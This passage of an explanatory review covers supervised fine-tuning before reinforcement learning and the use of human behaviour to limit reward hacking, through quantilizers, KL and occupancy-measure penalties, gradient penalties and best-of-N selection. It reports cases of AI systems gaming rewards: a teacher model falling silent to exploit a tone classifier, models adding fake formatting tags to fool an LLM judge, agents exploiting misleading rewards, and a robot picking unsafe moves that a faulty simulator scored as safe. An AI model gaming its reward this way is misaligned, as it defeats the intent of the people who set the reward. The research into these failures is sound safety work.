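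The protective examples for the shop and household tasks were the model's own unfiltered attempts, including failures. They can't have contained strategies the model lacked, so the prior explanation doesn't account for the benefit. They seem to have worked as rehearsal, strengthening what the model could already do before later training could overwrite it.

Liu and colleagues also improved robustness without demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent observed. This raised average success in the other environments in all six comparisons. For instance, when the version with SFT trained in the shop, the added details raised its later success on household tasks from 17.0% to 25.8%. Varied practice again provided some of the robustness that one might credit to demonstrations.

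### Weak and strong starting models

Whether SFT should come first depends largely on what the starting model can already do. A weak model may need it. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the laboratory tasks stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. SFT with expert demonstrations raised it to 18%, and reinforcement learning then added another 20 points. The model in Chu and colleagues' card game needed SFT simply because it could not produce answers that the program could mark. In both cases demonstrations let the model start earning reward, as the exploration explanation predicts.

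A stronger model may already solve some of the problems, so it has less to gain from examples and more to lose. R1-Zero learned without SFT because its much larger base model occasionally succeeded from the start. Yu, Guo and colleagues warn that solutions written by someone else can be so unlike a model's own that imitating them degrades its existing abilities. Hu and colleagues conclude from several studies that reinforcement learning can only partly repair the damage SFT does to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

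The form of the examples also affects how well reinforcement learning generalizes. Hu and colleagues describe experiments with artificial reasoning tasks built from simple skills. Reinforcement learning helped the model combine these skills to solve unfamiliar problems when SFT had taught them one at a time, but generalized poorly when SFT had taught complete solutions. A model taught complete solutions may also follow them instead of learning to find its own.

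### Examples with wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues tested more directly what a weaker model needs from its examples. They used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores and went through identical reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon failing attempts, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of these. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in successful attempts, and Llama had little of this behaviour to strengthen.

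The researchers therefore gave Llama a short SFT stage on Countdown solutions, written by Claude-3.5-Sonnet, that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the examples all showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers.

They also tried examples with empty reasoning, and others with meaningless filler as long as the reasoning in the real examples. Llama, the weaker model, stayed at about 30% to 35% with both kinds. Empty reasoning made Qwen, the stronger model, worse, because it stopped trying the useful habits it had started with.

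The success of examples with wrong answers best supports the exploration explanation. The examples only had to show the model how to look for a solution, even if they did not reach a correct one, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the searches that succeeded. The narrowing explanation fits less well, because the empty and filler examples also restricted the model's responses but did not help it. A limited version of the prior explanation is still plausible, because checking and backtracking are useful knowledge that the filler examples lacked.

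That knowledge can come from sources other than new human demonstrations, including text people have already written. Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's original training on mathematical web pages filtered to bring out the same habits, and Llama again improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Yu, Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandra and colleagues in which solutions paraphrased by a language model, even with errors, could teach reasoning better than solutions constructed by hand.

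## Human behaviour as protection against a wrong reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that earns it by mistake. The self-play cars that drove around a stop line lost no reward for it, and the robot hand that knocked over a cup still got the contents into the bowl. Researchers call this reward hacking. People seldom do either, so a policy that stays close to human behaviour should be less likely to find such exploits, though how much less likely depends on how the policy is constrained.

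### Choosing from the best tenth of human actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple constraint, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their expected reward, then picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it picks the action with the highest expected reward among those people ever take.

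If D(a) is the human probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

Suppose a program chooses among 10,000 trading strategies that people use equally often, and its reward is profit. One strategy makes the most money by crashing the market, which does 1,000,000 units of harm. A person picks it once in 10,000 times, so the expected harm is 100. A program that maximizes profit picks it every time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 most profitable strategies, so the expected harm is 1,000, ten times the human level. The expected harm is at most ten times the human level whichever strategies are harmful, so the designer doesn't need to know what the reward left out.

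The bound applies to a single choice. If a program quantilizes three choices in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 (10³) times as likely as it is among people. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward never underestimates an action's value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee weakens if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose a tenth of human actions have a hidden harm of 9 and the rest have a hidden benefit of 1. These effects average out to zero among people, but if the harmful tenth also earns the most reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes a harm of 9 every time. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, there is no guarantee.

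Carey tested the idea with recordings of people playing three simple games, each with a misleading reward. The quantilizers cloned only the recordings that earned the most reward. Agents trained to maximize the reward exploited it in all three games. In one, a car in a valley earned reward for being far to the right, although the real goal was to reach the finish quickly, and the car stayed on the right-hand hill. In the other two, a hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers.

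The quantilizers avoided the worst of this and did better than the maximizers. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they cloned the best 1% of recordings; in the other two games they did somewhat worse. Human data gave useful protection, but combining it with the faulty reward added little.

### What an imitator fails to rule out

Developers more often use a KL penalty than a quantilizer. The penalty limits the policy's average divergence from human behaviour but does not cap the probability of each action. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from human behaviour. Another policy with the same divergence could take an action that humans take one time in a million about a fifth of the time, while the quantilizer could take it at most once in 100,000 times.

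The anchor is also usually an imitator that only approximates what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the protection. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from people to the imitator is about 0.01, so the imitator scores very well on the usual training measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet the divergence from the policy to people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

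Such errors are hardest to avoid in new situations. The recordings are equally consistent with people carrying on as usual after an unprecedented event and with people switching to a completely different behaviour. A careful imitator has to give both possibilities some weight, and reinforcement learning can then push the policy towards whichever earns more reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about human behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe a switch to reward-maximizing behaviour after a new event, the program with the switch has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight of the program without it. Compared with following the original program, switching therefore adds at most 20 · ln 2, or about 14 nats,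 to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator. This increase occurs only once, however long the policy then keeps maximizing reward. More human data helps extremely slowly, because some simple events always remain unprecedented.

Nobody could build this imitator, so the researchers looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a second program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. The original Mixtral was also the anchor. The researchers set a strict limit on the teacher's total KL divergence from it over a 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty.

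With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, which counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns, since Mixtral tends to continue a pattern of silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not stay completely silent, but it used almost all of the 10 nats to move towards silence.

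Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e¹⁰ is about 22,000) would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. A language model judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat run because it had earned much less reward. The results support the claim that a policy can exploit an imitator's tolerance of simple patterns, but they do not test the theoretical claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple.

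One proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three models put the probability of an action at 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator uses 0. When the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, limiting the agent's KL divergence from this imitator limits its divergence from the person at least as tightly. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, so the proposal could not be tested.

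### Rare errors with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail even when the anchor is a perfect copy of human behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of the true value and an error. It shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn unlimited measured reward with almost no divergence from the anchor and no gain in true value.

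Suppose the anchor's outputs have a reward error larger than t with probability 1/t². For t = 1,000, that is one output in a million. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 in expected reward, with a KL divergence from the anchor of about 0.08. The divergence needed for the same gain keeps shrinking as the errors become rarer and more extreme. For t = 1,000,000, the policy needs to produce such outputs only once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is only 0.00015.

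With light-tailed errors, a small divergence can bring only a small gain in measured reward. If the true value also has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it, weakening the penalty can raise the true value indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's replies, and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would receive an unusually high score. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of divergence.

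This suggests that extreme errors were not a serious problem for those two models, although the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Capping the reward also prevents this kind of failure. But the silent teacher's reward was always between 0 and 1, so a bounded reward doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting an uncertain imitator.

### Constraining situations instead of actions

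A policy can stay close to the anchor in each action and still reach states that the anchor never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin, with a reward that puts too much weight on the drug's price. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any single action, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

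They therefore constrain the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The policy maximizes

J − λ · √χ²( μ_π ‖ μ_base )

where J is the measured reward, and μ_π and μ_base are the occupancy measures of the policy and of a trusted base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over what the policy does. As in the style reward for walking, a classifier that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour provides an estimate of the divergence.

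χ² penalizes a policy much more heavily than KL does for spending time in situations the base policy rarely visits. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 0.1%, KL is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, KL rises to 0.60 but χ² rises to almost 100. χ² also helps with heavy tails, because in the example with ever rarer errors, KL shrinks towards zero while χ² stays at about 100.

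Laidlaw and colleagues tested both approaches in simulations where they knew the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the measured reward was average speed, and an unconstrained policy learned to make cars block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. In the pandemic simulation, the reward left out the political cost of restrictions. In a simple grid world, a robot was rewarded for watering tomatoes, but it could also earn that reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin values are in thousands.

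| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each penalty prevented the disastrous results of unconstrained training. In the insulin task, only the occupancy penalty brought a real improvement over the base policy, with 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the figure was only 11%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report each method at its best penalty strength, judged by the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

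The base policy doesn't have to be human. The traffic base policy follows a standard model of human driving, but the theory requires only that the measured and true rewards be correlated in the situations the base policy visits. This fits the narrowing explanation, since any trustworthy policy could provide the constraint. It also means the method inherits its base policy's faults. If that policy is a learned imitator, its occupancy measure includes situations that only the imitator's errors would produce.

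Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the policy against the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation r with the measured one. Their penalty resembles the original but is heavier. When measured rewards are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, its weight relative to the reward is √(1−r²)/r instead of √(1−r²), or 1.73 instead of 0.87 at r = 0.5. Their policies, trained for the worst case, had better worst-case results than the original method's across several simulations.

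### Tests with language models and a robot policy

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, constraining the occupancy measure is equivalent to constraining actions, so a penalty on the reply is enough. Whether it helps depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answer exactly, and in others a language model judged it. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model actually solved.

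| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When the judge supplied the reward and there was no KL penalty, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Models added unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags that misled the judge. A KL penalty prevented this collapse. With the exact check, however, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of two recent model families, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

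The gradient penalty did best in all four cases without keeping the model close to its starting point. It discourages solutions where a small change in the policy would greatly change the reward, on the theory that a reward's errors often form narrow peaks. The penalty contains no information about human behaviour, so its success is further evidence for the narrowing explanation. It might not help if the reward wrongly favours a broad range of bad answers. The models tested were far smaller than leading models, and only the 0.5-billion-parameter results combine several training runs.

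A robot can also choose only among actions that are already plausible under its policy. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew N candidate movements from π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, and used a simulator to choose the best. This makes any movement at most N times as likely as before, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. But the robot chooses again after every five steps, for up to 200 steps, so the limit applies separately to each of up to 40 choices.

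The researchers added errors to the simulator that scored the movements. Across 60 simulated tasks, increasing N from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators, compared with 49.8% with an accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% without selection to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and 4.5% with the accurate one. Choosing among the policy's own suggestions therefore helped on average, despite the errors.

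Some tasks went much worse. In one group involving simulated human hands, increasing N from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group because it showed the problem clearly, and each figure comes from 50 attempts. They also found that larger values of N led the robot to choose more unsafe movements that the simulator wrongly classified as safe, so rejecting every movement it flagged as unsafe would not have prevented these choices.

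The robot did somewhat better when it chose movements at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. With one kind of simulator error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, but with another it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every kind of error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar rule as offering finer control between the original model and full reward maximization.

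### Better-than-human solutions and human faults

A constraint that blocks unknown exploits also blocks unknown improvements, because both are rare in human behaviour. If people play an excellent Go move once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will play it at most once in 100,000 times. AlphaGo Zero's new variations and the unrestricted hand's single hammer blow were similar departures from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

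Keeping a policy close to human behaviour makes little sense when the reward is accurate. In Go, the reward for winning matches the goal exactly, so there is no error to exploit, and human habits only limit the policy. Staying close to human behaviour makes more sense in driving or medical treatment, where nobody can write down everything that matters and a single bad exploit could outweigh many small improvements.

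Staying close to human behaviour gives little protection against harmful things that people do often. Suppose 5% of recorded drivers speed dangerously, and the reward favours arriving early. The speeding drivers will all be in the top tenth by reward, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will speed half the time, ten times as often as the recorded drivers. It would still hardly ever drive around a stop line, because almost nobody does. Removing the speeding drivers from the recordings would solve the problem, but only if the designer already knew that speeding was harmful. In that case, a penalty in the reward could also work.
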